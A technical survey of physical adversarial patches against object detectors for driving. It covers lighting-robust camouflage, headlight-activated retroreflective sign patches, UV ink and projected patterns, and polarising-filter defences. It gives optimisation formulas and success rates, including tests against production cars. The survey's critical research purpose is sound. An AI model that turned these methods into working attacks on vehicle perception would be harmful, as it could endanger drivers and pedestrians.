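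## Can a patch be designed to work in changing light?

An attacker can make a patch less sensitive to changes in light by designing it for many lighting conditions. Researchers have tried three methods: randomly changing the brightness and colours of the training pictures, training a network to imitate simulated weather and darkness, and lighting a digital pedestrian to match a reconstructed street. The last two methods make attacks clearly stronger on average. Their effect at night is less clear because most published results are averages over many conditions.

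### Random changes of brightness and colour

The simplest method adds random changes in brightness, contrast or colour to the transformations in EOT. The ranges are usually narrow. *Vision Transformers* (2025) describes patches trained with brightness shifts of at most 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and contrast factors between 0.8 and 1.2. In *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), an attack on traffic-light detectors, the brightness factor is between 0.4 and 1.6, the same range Lee and Kolter used in 2019.

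Some attacks now change the whole picture and not just the patch. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, compute each training picture as

$$x_{\text{aug}} = \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,T(x) + \eta,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

where

- $x$ is a photograph with the patch already in it;
- $T$ is a random rotation, change of size or change of perspective;
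- $\alpha$ is a random brightness factor close to 1;
- $\eta$ is random noise;
- "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

This avoids the mismatch of a dark patch on a pedestrian in full sun. The formula also includes noise and clipping, but neither works as it does in a night photograph. The noise has the same strength in every training picture, while a real camera's pictures get grainier as the light fades. A low $\alpha$ also turns a white headlight grey, whereas a real headlight is bright enough to stay white in a much darker picture.

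A single brightness factor also doesn't account for where the light comes from. A street lamp lights a pedestrian's shoulders more than their trousers, and headlights may reach one pedestrian but not another a few metres away. Multiplying the whole picture by 0.5 doesn't reproduce either effect. It also leaves the ratios between red, green and blue unchanged, so it can't reproduce the effect of a coloured lamp.

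Researchers rarely test whether these random changes help. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) include a "slight color perturbation" in training and describe their patch as robust to changes in illumination. Their ablation, a test that removes one component of a method at a time to see how much it contributes, covered four other components but not the colour changes.

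### A renderer trained on simulated weather

A more realistic method has to calculate both how light changes the pattern and how each change to the pattern affects the final picture. A driving simulator such as CARLA can calculate only the effect of light. An ordinary differentiable renderer, which draws 3D objects and calculates gradients, can show the effect of changing the pattern, but it lights every object with its own fixed lamp.

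Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *RAUCA*, combined the two. They computed camouflage that covers a whole car, so it is much larger than a typical patch, but the optimisation works the same way:

1. They took pictures of a white virtual car in CARLA under 16 conditions, which combined four heights of the sun with four densities of fog, and cut the car out of each picture.
2. The differentiable renderer drew the same car from the same viewpoint with the current pattern on it, in its own standard light.
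3. A neural network used the picture of the white car to estimate how the scene's light and fog change the car's appearance, and applied those changes to the patterned car.
4. They put the result back into the original background, ran the detector and used the gradients to improve the pattern.

Zhou and colleagues took the idea for the network in the third step from two earlier car camouflages, DTA and ACTIVE. They combined it with a renderer that fits the pattern more precisely to the car's surface, and with training in varied weather. The network outputs two maps, $M$ and $A$, with a value for every pixel:

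$$X_{\text{lit}} = M \odot X_{\text{plain}} + A$$

Here $X_{\text{plain}}$ is the car in standard light, $X_{\text{lit}}$ is the car in the light of the scene, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Multiplication can darken a shaded door, and addition can add fog or a reflection over the paint. Hingun and colleagues relight road signs with the same form of equation, but use only one pair of values for a whole sign. Zhou and colleagues trained the network in advance on cars in nine plain colours, comparing its output with CARLA's pictures of those cars.

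Two of the four sun positions used in training were below the horizon. The researchers later noted that CARLA stays dark whenever the sun is that low, so half of the conditions were dark and none was twilight.

They then printed the camouflage, stuck it on a 1:12 scale model of the car, and photographed it at noon, in the afternoon and at night. They photographed a bare model and several earlier camouflages, trained without varied weather, in the same way. The table shows YOLOv3's AP for cars. The last two columns give the share of the bare car's AP that each camouflage removed in the same light.

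| Camouflage | Noon | Afternoon | Night | Share removed, noon | Share removed, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.728 | | |
| FCA | 0.488 | 0.547 | 0.462 | 40% | 37% |
| DTA | 0.382 | 0.438 | 0.379 | 53% | 48% |
| ACTIVE | 0.253 | 0.264 | 0.242 | 69% | 67% |
| RAUCA | 0.252 | 0.191 | 0.137 | 69% | 81% |

Because the researchers also photographed the bare car at night, we can separate the effect of the camouflage from that of darkness. RAUCA was as strong as ACTIVE at noon and considerably stronger at night, as we would expect if training in the dark helped. The three older camouflages were slightly weaker at night than at noon, but with only 144 pictures of each car in each light, differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

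These results look better for the attacker than those for the pedestrian filmed at night, probably because the conditions were easier. The camera was 5 to 15 centimetres from the model car, equivalent to 0.6 to 1.8 metres from a real one. At that range, each part of the pattern covers many pixels, so noise has little effect. The paper doesn't give the illuminance either, and an AP of 0.728 for the bare car suggests it was still easy to detect. The test shows that camouflage can work in dim light at very close range, but not that it works on an unlit road at driving distance.

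Training an attack on a condition also doesn't guarantee that it will work best in that condition. In artificial fog from a smoke machine, DTA and ACTIVE lowered the AP to about 0.16, while RAUCA lowered it only to 0.200, although its training included fog. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this happened because the density of the smoke varied between cars.

Their ablation shows why the network matters. It gives YOLOv3's AP for the car in simulation, where the bare car scored 0.70.

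| Training scenes | Ordinary renderer | Renderer with the lighting network |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of weather | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 16 kinds of weather | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the ordinary renderer, adding varied weather to the training scenes made the attack slightly less effective, probably because the background became dark or foggy while the car stayed brightly lit. A patch pasted into a night photograph without relighting has the same mismatch. Training on dark scenes helps only if the renderer darkens the pattern too.

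The same team's follow-up, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), allows a direct comparison with random brightness changes. It improves the renderer so that gradients reach every point of the flat image the team prints, and it adds random changes of brightness, contrast, size and position to the finished picture. The table shows the car's AP in simulation, averaged over six detectors.

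| Change to the training | AP before | AP after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random brightness, contrast, size and position | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| Add the lighting network to the ordinary renderer | 0.201 | 0.091 |
| Replace one kind of weather with 16 | 0.233 | 0.170 |

The lighting network lowered the AP by 0.110, while the random changes lowered it by only 0.013. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the team tested the random changes in a system that already varied the light realistically. But the 0.201 result seems to come from a version with the random changes and without the network, so the random changes evidently can't replace the network.

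A revised set of 16 conditions, with one dark sun position instead of two, lowered the AP further, from 0.170 to 0.082. The team also varied the viewpoints more and made the simulated surface look like a printed sticker, so the improvement may not be due to having fewer night scenes.

The new camouflage improved on the original much less in real photographs than in simulation. In simulated weather that neither version had trained on, AP was 0.171 with the original and 0.084 with the new one. On scale models photographed in sunlight, shade and darkness, AP fell only from 0.477 to 0.448, compared with 0.924 for a bare car. Zhou and colleagues report only the average of the three lighting conditions, so the follow-up doesn't confirm the original's good result at night.

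More recent tools try to make the simulation more realistic. *UNDREAM* (Phute, 2025) connects a photorealistic simulator to a differentiable renderer and lets the attacker control weather and lighting. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) uses lighting information recorded from CARLA for each image, so its renderer does not have to infer the light from a white car. Neither change alone adds the noise a real camera produces at night.

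### Relighting a pedestrian in a reconstructed street

For MotionPatch, Wang and colleagues rebuilt real street scenes from camera pictures and lidar measurements recorded by Waymo's test cars. They used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged, coloured blobs in space. A program can draw the blobs from any viewpoint and calculate how far away each point is. They then added animated digital pedestrians with the adversarial pattern on their clothes and matched the light on them to the surroundings.

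The first step estimates the general light. The program measures how bright white surfaces appear in the scene, and takes the tint of the light from bright pixels with little colour of their own. It then shades each point of the pedestrian according to the direction the surface faces:

$$E_{\text{base}} = g\,\tau\,\min\!\left\{1,\left(\frac{\bar w}{w_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\gamma}\right\}\big(a_{\text{amb}} + a_{\text{dir}}\max(0,\;\mathbf n\cdot\boldsymbol\ell)\big)$$

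where

- $\bar w$ is the white level of the scene, and $w_{\text{ref}}$ that of a normally lit one;
- $\gamma$ sets how strongly the pedestrian darkens with the scene;
- $\tau$ is the tint, with one value each for red, green and blue;
- $g$ corrects for places that are brighter or darker than the rest of the scene;
- $a_{\text{amb}}$ is the light that arrives evenly from all sides, and $a_{\text{dir}}$ the light from one main direction $\boldsymbol\ell$;
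- $\mathbf n$ is the direction the surface faces, so the last term is largest where the surface faces the light and zero where it faces away.

In dark scenes, the program also searches the picture for small regions that are much brighter than their surroundings, which are probably lamps. It uses the distance to each region to place the lamp in 3D. A point on the pedestrian then receives from lamp $j$ an amount proportional to

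$$h_j = \frac{\max(0,\;\mathbf n\cdot\mathbf v_j)}{1+(d_j/r_j)^2}$$

where $\mathbf v_j$ is the direction from the point to the lamp, $d_j$ is the distance, and $r_j$ controls how quickly the light weakens. A surface facing a lamp gets half of the maximum at a distance of $r_j$ and a tenth at three times that distance. The back of the same pedestrian gets nothing. The program weights each lamp by its colour and strength, and gives low lamps that aren't red an additional beam, presumably because they are headlights and not tail lights. The sum over all lamps is $E_{\text{loc}}$.

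The last step combines the two kinds of light:

$$C = \text{clip}\Big\{\Gamma\big[\,\text{clip}(\rho\,E_{\text{base}}) + \rho\,E_{\text{loc}}\,\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\rho$ is the pattern's own colour in values proportional to light, $\Gamma$ converts the result back to ordinary pixel values, and $C$ is the colour in the finished picture. Both clipping steps limit values to between 0 and 1, so a lamp close to the pedestrian can overexpose the pattern, as it would in a photograph.

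The optimisation then works backwards from the detector's score to the pixels, and from the pixels through these formulas to the pattern. Wang and colleagues keep the estimated light and the shapes fixed during this calculation, so only the pattern changes. Under a typical tone curve, changing the pattern at a spot that gets 5% of full light alters the pixel value only about a quarter as much as the same change would in full light. Where the picture clips, small changes to the pattern have no effect. Dark and overexposed areas may therefore influence the final pattern less than well-lit ones do.

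This models night lighting much more fully than a random brightness factor does, but it still has gaps. It detects only lamps visible in the picture, so it would miss a street lamp above the frame and the car's own headlights, except where they brighten the scene in general. Lamps in the model also light the pedestrian through obstacles, because the formula for $h_j$ has no term for shadows. The formulas add no noise, and the brightest lamps are clipped in the original recording, so their true strength is unknown.

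### What the ablation shows about night

The full MotionPatch had an attack success rate (ASR) of 84.95% against YOLOv5. Wang and colleagues cite Thys and colleagues for this measure. When they trained the pattern in uniform light instead of using the lighting model, the ASR fell to 71.24%. Removing each of the other components lowered the ASR by about as much or more, to 59.83% without the pedestrians' movement, 62.09% without the reconstructed scenes, and 74.52% without the loss term that rewards hiding the pedestrian in consecutive frames.

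The lighting model clearly helps on average, but the average is weak evidence of how well it works at night, because the main results don't separate day from night. The test set has 3,572 frames from 18 scenes. If two of those scenes were dark and all scenes counted equally, an average of 85% could mean 95% by day and 5% at night, or 83% by day and 100% at night.

Under the same assumption, night scenes could account for only part of the improvement. Raising the success rate in two scenes from 0 to 100% would add 11 percentage points to the average, but the lighting model added almost 14. Unless the test set has more than two night scenes, at least part of the improvement came from better shading and tint by day.

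The test scenes are also digital, and the same lighting model was presumably applied to the pedestrians in them. If so, the pattern trained with that model had an advantage over the one trained in uniform light, whether or not the model matches the light on real streets. The only real-world test of MotionPatch in the dark used the filmed pedestrian, whom the detector found more often at night than by day. That test did not include a pattern trained without the lighting model for comparison.

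### Transfer to newer detectors

Wang and colleagues also tested a pattern computed on YOLOv5 against 15 other detectors. It transferred well to most conventional detectors but much less well to those built on vision-language models, which find objects from a written description. In the table, "best earlier attack" is the highest ASR among the six older patterns in their comparison.

| Detector | MotionPatch ASR | Best earlier attack |
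|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 80.91% | 50.74% |
| YOLOv8 | 79.28% | 51.88% |
| RT-DETR (transformer) | 36.47% | 13.47% |
| Grounding DINO (language) | 39.76% | 21.21% |
| Rex-Omni (language) | 29.32% | 12.74% |
| LocateAnything (language) | 28.68% | 14.63% |
| VisionReasoner (language) | 19.05% | 11.26% |

YOLO26 is several generations newer than YOLOv5, so replacing an old detector with a newer one from the same family gives little protection. The low figure for RT-DETR shows that a detector can resist the pattern better without a language model.

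Two other transfer results, for Faster R-CNN (68.96%) and Deformable DETR (79.94%), are doubtful because the same figures appear in a table of white-box attacks. A pattern computed on YOLOv5 is very unlikely to score exactly the same as one computed on the target itself, so one of the tables is probably mislabelled. All these figures are averages over the same scenes, and none shows whether the pattern transfers as well at night.

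### Does robustness to light cost strength?

In principle, a patch designed for all lighting should be weaker in any one kind of light than a patch designed only for that light. With EOT, how well the patch works in each kind of light depends on how often that light appears in training. The table shows two hypothetical patches.

| Pattern | Success by day | Success at night | Average, 10% night scenes | Average, 50% night scenes |
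|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight specialist | 90% | 30% | 84% | 60% |
| Compromise | 80% | 70% | 79% | 75% |

Including night scenes in the training set does not guarantee that Expectation over Transformation (EOT) will produce a patch that works at night. If a tenth of the scenes are dark, EOT still produces a patch specialized for daylight, which mostly fails at night. If half are dark, it produces a patch that compromises between day and night performance.

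Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, address this problem by training more often on the conditions in which the attack does worst. They keep a difficulty score $s_i$ for each combination of viewing angle, distance and light, based on how confident the detector has recently remained, and choose combination $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where a lower $T$ concentrates the training more strongly on the hardest cases. They show that this is equivalent to minimising a smooth version of the worst result instead of the average.

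Lou and colleagues tested their car camouflage, R-PGA, in six simulated conditions, one of them dark. Averaged over these conditions and six detectors, the car's AP was 0.613 without camouflage, 0.226 with RAUCA, 0.133 with RAUCA's successor and 0.068 with R-PGA. They also changed the renderer, using Gaussian splatting that separates a surface's own colour from the light on it, so the hard cases don't account for all of the improvement. The hard cases they map are viewing angles, averaged over light and distance. The average AP doesn't show that the method helps at night, though it could.

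Woo and Lee measured the trade-off more directly by training patches for cars with and without their random weather effects, which include darkening by any amount. The table shows the results for a patch on the roof. A lower mAP or a larger fall in the objectness score means a stronger attack.

| Weather effects in training | mAP, original pictures | mAP, altered pictures | Fall in objectness, original | Fall in objectness, altered |
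|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.060 | 0.071 | 73% | 64% |
| Yes | 0.041 | 0.064 | 54% | 54% |

The two measures give conflicting results. Woo and Lee rely on the objectness score and conclude that the weather effects don't help and may even weaken the attack. But the effects made the patch stronger as measured by mAP, even on unaltered pictures. The results also conflict for both of the other patch arrangements they tried. The mAP is closer to what matters in practice, because it depends on which cars the detector still finds, but it also depends on false alarms and on how the detector ranks its boxes. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the weather effects weaken the attack.

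In tests on scale models, RAUCA matched ACTIVE at noon and beat it at night, so these results don't show that designing for changing light makes RAUCA less effective by day either. But the two methods differ in many ways besides how they handle light, and a version of RAUCA trained only on daylight might have done better at noon.

Designing a patch for changing light may reduce its effectiveness only slightly if the pattern already has to work from a distance, because the large, high-contrast areas this requires also survive noise best. Training can't help if the camera doesn't record the pattern at all. The *SwitchPatch* attack, for example, almost never worked in strong daylight, even though its optimisation included the intensity of the coloured light.

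One pattern can therefore probably help an attacker both by day and at night, at least at close range and with some street lighting. To measure how much effectiveness a pattern loses by being designed for both, researchers would have to compute two patterns with the same method, one from day scenes only and one from day and night scenes, and test both in each kind of light alongside a target with no patch.

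## Can a patch be harmless by day and work only at night?

A patch can blend into a road sign by day and fool a detector after dark if a light source other than daylight shines on it. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) built a patch that reacts to a car's own headlights. But it starts to work before sunset and has little effect on some detectors. Other attacks of this kind need an extra lamp or projector near the target, and daylight weakens them too.

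### Why headlights change the patch

Retroreflective material uses tiny glass beads or prisms beneath a coloured film to send light back towards the lamp. A car's camera is close enough to the headlights to catch the returning light, while a pedestrian at the roadside sees little of it. Tsuruoka and colleagues matched the material's colour to the part of the sign it covers, so the two look alike in daylight.

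The brightness of a surface that gets both daylight and headlights is roughly

$$L = \frac{\rho E}{\pi} + R\,E_h$$

where

- $L$ is the brightness seen from the car, in candelas per square metre;
- $E$ is the illuminance from daylight and street lamps, and $\rho$ the share of it that the surface scatters;
- $E_h$ is the illuminance from the headlights;
- $R$ is the coefficient of retroreflection, the brightness that the surface returns per lux of headlight.

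Real road signs are retroreflective too, so the patch has to return noticeably more light than the sign. The table assumes hypothetical values in which the headlights add 5 lux, both surfaces scatter 10% of the daylight, and $R$ is 60 for the patch and 20 for the sign.

| Surrounding light | Brightness of patch | Brightness of sign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 lux | 300 | 100 | 3.0 |
| 900 lux | 329 | 129 | 2.6 |
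| 10,000 lux | 618 | 418 | 1.5 |
| 50,000 lux | 1,892 | 1,692 | 1.1 |

Daylight adds the same amount of light to the patch and the sign, so the patch stands out less as daylight increases. Distance matters less in the dark, because the light from the headlights weakens on both surfaces together. Tsuruoka and colleagues calculate that the material's reflectance changes by less than 2% between 15 and 50 metres.

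This patch is a plain shape whose effect comes from its position, size and brightness, whereas most adversarial patches depend on a computed pattern. The plain shape has no fine detail for noise to destroy, and the clipping of bright pixels to their maximum value helps it. By day, a red patch made from the strongest of four materials had red, green and blue pixel values of 94, 36 and 18. In headlights, the values were 255, 255 and 254, which is almost pure white. The weakest material turned yellow because its blue value reached only 80.

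### Rewarding failure at night and success by day

To choose the position and size of the patch, Tsuruoka and colleagues simulated the sign in daylight and in headlights. Their 3D software had no setting for retroreflection, so they used an imaginary reflecting surface that always faces the incoming light. They set its strength from the material's data sheet, calculated its tint from the colours of the film and the lamp, and adjusted its roughness until the simulated colours matched photographs. They then looked for

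$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\,s(X_{\text{night}}) - \alpha\, s(X_{\text{day}})\,\big]$$

where

- $p$ is the position and size of the patch, up to a maximum size;
- $X_{\text{night}}$ and $X_{\text{day}}$ are the simulated pictures;
- $s$ is the model's confidence in the correct sign;
- $\alpha$ is the weight of the daytime goal, which they set to 1;
- $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over random changes of light and camera angle, as in EOT.

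A patch that leaves the score at 0.9 by day and lowers it to 0.2 at night has an objective value of −0.7. One that lowers it to 0.3 by day and 0.05 at night has a value of only −0.25, although it hides the sign better at night. But the objective doesn't include the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, scores of 0.8 by day and 0.25 at night would make the attack succeed, but the search would instead select a patch with scores of 0.95 and 0.35, which leaves the sign detected at night.

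The search needs only the model's scores. It tries many patches, learns which positions and sizes tend to work, and concentrates on those.

The simulated colour matters because earlier work assumed that every reflection is white. Tsuruoka and colleagues compared patches designed under that assumption with patches designed using their physical model. The table shows attack success rates for two maximum sizes, counting both missed and mislabelled signs as successes.

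| Material, by strength of reflection | Colour in headlights | Smaller patch, white assumed | Smaller patch, physical model | Larger patch, white assumed | Larger patch, physical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Yellow | 25% | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Second weakest | Pale yellow | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Second strongest | Cream | 35% | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| Strongest | White | 75% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

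The physical model helped most with the yellow material, where the white assumption is least accurate. With the strongest material, the model did better at one size and slightly worse at the other. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials each, so differences of 5 or 10 percentage points mean little.

The white assumption also appears in the team's first test of the idea, *WIP*, by Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2024). They took 20 photographs of a stop sign at each distance and ran a small YOLOv3 model on them. The last column below shows conditional attack success, estimated from the totals.

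| Distance | Bare sign missed | Simulated attack success | Real attack success | Conditional success, real patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 m | 15% | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| 7 m | 45% | 100% | 50% | 9% |

At 7 metres, the simulation predicted that the attack would always succeed. With the real sign, the raw success rate was 50%, but the detector missed the sign almost as often without the patch. The white assumption can't explain the whole gap between the simulated and real results, because the simulation was too pessimistic at 3 metres.

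### How dark does it have to be?

For their 2025 paper, Tsuruoka and colleagues photographed a patched stop sign from 15 metres, with headlights on, as daylight faded. They used a YOLOv5 model trained on ARTS, a set of US road-sign images.

| Light | Time | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,170 lux | More than 20 minutes before sunset | 41.5% |
| 900 lux | About 20 minutes before sunset | 85.9% |
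| 530 lux | About 10 minutes before sunset | 100% |

The patch was therefore fully effective in about a hundred times more light than a residential street gets at night. The change is also sharper than the brightness ratios in the hypothetical example suggest, probably because a small drop in confidence can push a sign below the threshold.

The stop-sign patch works more or less only at night, but a patch on a 65 mph speed-limit sign worked in over 90% of images in up to 4,000 lux. It could therefore cause misreadings in the late afternoon if a car has its headlights on. The speed-limit sign's reading is easier to change, perhaps because speed-limit signs differ mainly in their digits, while the stop sign has a unique shape.

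Tsuruoka and colleagues expect the attack to work in tunnels, at about 54 lux, and in overcast or rainy weather, which they put at about 100 lux. Tunnels are a reasonable example, but only very dark clouds reduce daylight to 100 lux. On an ordinary cloudy day the stop-sign patch would probably be much weaker.

They also drove towards the signs in the dark at 5, 15 and 25 km/h with a dashboard camera. The stop-sign patch fooled YOLOv5 in 94.7% to 100% of frames beyond 35 metres, but in only 44.5% to 73.5% between 15 and 20 metres. It fooled a classifier that labels a cropped picture of the sign in 87.2% to 98.6% of frames beyond 35 metres and 28.0% to 78.2% between 15 and 20 metres. The abstract's figure of at least 93.4% beyond 35 metres holds for both models only at 5 and 15 km/h. The speed-limit patch succeeded in at least 96.2% of frames at every distance and speed.

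The effect may be weaker close up partly because of the angle between the headlights and the camera. Retroreflected light returns in a narrow cone around the lamp. A camera half a metre above the headlights is 1.9 degrees off its centre at 15 metres but only 0.6 degrees at 45 metres. In a static test at 15 metres, raising the camera by half a metre cut the success of the stop-sign patch against the classifier to zero. The same change made no difference to the YOLOv5 detector, so the angle can't be the whole explanation.

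Another reason may be that the detector misses distant signs anyway. Both models recognised the bare signs in every picture from 15 metres, but the paper gives no such baseline for the longer distances in the driving test. Some of the high success rates beyond 35 metres may therefore be inflated by signs that were too small for the models to recognise.

### Some detectors hardly react

The results depend heavily on the target detector's training data. The table shows simulated attack success for patches optimised separately against each detector. Mapillary is a collection of street images, and the team kept only its US stop signs and speed-limit signs. COCO is a general set of photographs.

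| Detector and training data | Stop sign, smaller patch | Stop sign, larger patch | Speed-limit sign, smaller patch | Speed-limit sign, larger patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ARTS | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN, Mapillary | 5% | 0% | 85% | 80% |
| YOLOv5, ARTS | 100% | 90% | Not given | Not given |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 0% | 68% | Not given | Not given |

For stop signs, the same type of detector almost always failed when trained on ARTS and almost never failed when trained on Mapillary. Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest that the Mapillary detector is harder to fool because it recognizes so few kinds of sign, which leaves few wrong labels it could give a stop sign. It was also much less accurate on ordinary pictures, with an mAP of 0.219 compared with 0.770 for the ARTS detector.

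A result of 0% does not prove that no patch would work, because the search can miss effective patches. The larger size limit allows every patch that the smaller one does, so a perfect search would never do worse with it, but several success rates fell. Testing a single size can also be misleading, because the COCO detector's failure rate rose from 0% to 68% with the larger limit.

Patches of random size and position fooled these four detectors in at most 13% of trials, so chance explains little of the attacks' success. But a patch designed for one detector may fail on another. Stop-sign patches computed on one ARTS detector fooled the other in 55% of trials, and those computed on the ARTS Faster R-CNN never fooled the Mapillary version.

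### Tests on production cars

Tsuruoka and colleagues then drove two 2024 cars, a Toyota and a Nissan, past a Japanese 30 km/h sign. Each car made 20 runs at 5 km/h with the patch and 20 without it, and the researchers recorded the speed limit shown on the dashboard.

| | Recognised without patch | Recognised with patch | Raw attack success | Conditional success, from totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
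| Toyota | 95% | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| Nissan | 90% | 25% | 75% | 72% |

The clean baseline makes this the most convincing result in the paper. The drop is far too large to be due to chance, although 20 runs are too few to tell which car is more vulnerable. In one example, the Toyota kept displaying the previous limit of 50, and in another the Nissan displayed 60.

According to the paper, earlier physical attacks on speed-limit signs had never fooled a commercial system. Production cars seem to store a sign once they have recognised it, so an attack that works in only some frames fails. Headlights keep a retroreflective patch bright during the whole approach, which may be why it does better. In the test, at 5 km/h, the cars had more than half a minute to recognise the sign. At 50 km/h they would have less than four seconds. This could help the attack by leaving fewer chances to recognise the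 sign, or weaken it by blurring the image. The test measured only what the car displayed, not whether it would have changed speed.

### Do people notice the patch?

Tsuruoka and colleagues asked 50 people to rate photographs of stop signs from 1 (very natural) to 5 (very unnatural), and kept the 37 responses that passed an attention check. The photographs showed the signs by day and at night, from three distances and from the positions of a driver and a pedestrian.

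| Sign | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.81 |
| Retroreflective patch designed for the detector | 1.94 |
| Retroreflective patch designed for the classifier | 2.04 |
| Two earlier sticker attacks | 3.69 and 4.19 |

On average, the patches looked almost as natural as a clean sign, but they looked less natural where it matters most, from the driver's position at night, 20 metres away. In that view the two patches scored 2.21 and 2.82, compared with 1.76 for the clean sign (lower is more natural). One of the sticker attacks scored 1.94 because its stickers had nearly disappeared in the dark.

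The study probably underestimates how visible the patches are to a driver. A computer screen cannot reproduce the glare of retroreflective material, and drivers sit close enough to their own headlights to see it. On the other hand, the participants were examining a sign, while a driver may only glance at it. A human would also still read the word "stop", even if the bright area looked odd.

### Polarising filters

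The most direct defence removes the reflection before the camera records it. Light from a headlight oscillates in all directions at right angles to its path, and a polarising filter lets through only one of them. Tsuruoka and colleagues put one filter on the headlight and another, turned by 90 degrees, on the camera. The patch largely preserves the direction of oscillation, so the second filter blocks its reflection. A matt surface scrambles the direction, so part of its light still gets through.

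At 15 metres, the two filters reduced attack success on the stop sign from 100% to zero for both the detector and the classifier. On the speed-limit sign, they reduced it to zero for the detector and to 25% for the classifier. Both models still recognised every unpatched sign with the filters in place. A single filter on the camera was much less reliable and had no effect on the speed-limit attacks.

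The abstract presents the 75% as a result against micro-prism materials, but the speed-limit patches in this test seem to have contained glass beads. The filters made glass-bead patches look dark, and a dark patch hardly shows on a red stop sign but adds a new disturbance to a white background. This probably explains the remaining 25%.

The filters also block light, which is already scarce at night. Even ideal filters would remove half of the headlight's output and then half of the scrambled light that returns. With a quarter of the photons, shot noise alone would halve the signal-to-noise ratio. Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest stronger headlights to compensate. Their explanation also treats the sign as a matt surface, but real signs are retroreflective, so the filters could dim the sign along with the patch. Any dimming did no harm at 15 metres, but they did not test the filters at the longer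 distances where a car first has to read the sign, or against an attacker who knows about the filters and chooses materials accordingly.

### Patterns that need an added light

Other attacks stay inactive until somebody shines a lamp or projector on the target. These devices can only add light. On a matt surface, the brightness ratio between a spot with the added light and one without it is

$$1 + \frac{E_{\text{added}}}{E_{\text{surroundings}}}$$

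A projector that adds 500 lux to a spot makes it six times as bright as the area next to it in a room at 100 lux, twice as bright at 500 lux, and only 1% brighter in sunlight of 50,000 lux. For the same amount of added light, daylight affects a retroreflective patch less because the patch concentrates the headlights' light towards the car. In the hypothetical example above, the patch returns almost 2,000 times as much of that light to the camera as matt paint of the same colour.

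Fluorescent ink is nearly transparent until ultraviolet light, which people can't see, makes it give off visible light. *ITPATCH* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this ink on road signs with an ultraviolet lamp nearby. The attacks were meant to make YOLOv3 detect a forged sign on a blank board or miss a real sign, and to make the classifier ResNet-50 mislabel a real sign.

| Light on the sign | Forged sign detected | Real sign missed | Real sign mislabelled |
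|---|---|---|---|
| 200 lux | 98.31% | 91.59% | 100% |
| 1,000 lux | 95.22% | 69.19% | 94.26% |
| 3,000 lux | 89.63% | 31.48% | 84.12% |

The paper's headline figure of 98.31% in low light applies to the forged sign. Hiding a real sign gets much harder in daylight, presumably because the camera sees more of the sign itself, while a forged sign on a blank board only needs a visible outline. Even the darkest condition in the table is about 40 times brighter than a residential street at night. The ink would probably glow more clearly on such a street, unless it overexposed the picture.

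The lamp has to be close to the sign, because air absorbs and scatters ultraviolet light. The attacker can leave a remote-controlled lamp at the roadside or shine one from a nearby car, but must first reach the sign to apply the ink. The ink becomes slightly visible within days. At 15 km/h, the success rate for forged signs fell from 98% to 83% with YOLOv3. Yuan and colleagues recorded the pictures with a production car's cameras but analysed them on a separate computer, so their results don't show how the car would react.

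*SwitchPatch* works best at twilight, when daylight no longer overpowers the coloured lamp but the detector can still recognise the sign without it. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the combined success rate against YOLOv3 rose from 0.3% with both colours at a quarter of full strength to 84.7% at full strength. But with a real lamp, the attempt to make the detector mislabel the sign failed when the light was too strong. An attacker would therefore have to place the lamp near the sign and adjust it to the surroundings.

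An attacker with a projector doesn't need to attach a patch to the target. Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, projected patterns onto a one-tenth-scale model car. They modelled how the car's paint changes the projected colours and how its curved body bends the pattern. In a room at 100 lux, YOLOv3 missed the car in every frame at the angles and distances most effective for the attack. The average miss rates over all angles at the shortest distance are much lower. The last two columns show results for Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector.

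| Room light | YOLOv3 misses, no pattern | YOLOv3 misses, pattern | Mask R-CNN misses, no pattern | Mask R-CNN misses, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 0% | 59% | 26% | 46% |
| 200 lux | 0% | 31% | 30% | 36% |
| 500 lux | 0% | 23% | 25% | 18% |

The pattern made little difference to Mask R-CNN at 200 lux, and at 500 lux the detector missed the car less often with the pattern than without it. Without the baselines, the attack would seem to work on Mask R-CNN in all three conditions.

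The small model also makes the attack look more practical than it is. A full-size car has a hundred times the surface area, so the same projector would light each part of it only a hundredth as brightly. The street would have to be at about 1 lux, darker than a typical residential street, to give the same contrast as the room at 100 lux. A brighter projector or a tighter beam could make up some of the difference. Zhou, Yan and Liu suggest that the attack could work outdoors below 400 lux, but this would take much stronger equipment than theirs. The attacker also has to stay close to the target and keep the pattern aligned with it, so parked cars and traffic cones are easier targets than moving vehicles.

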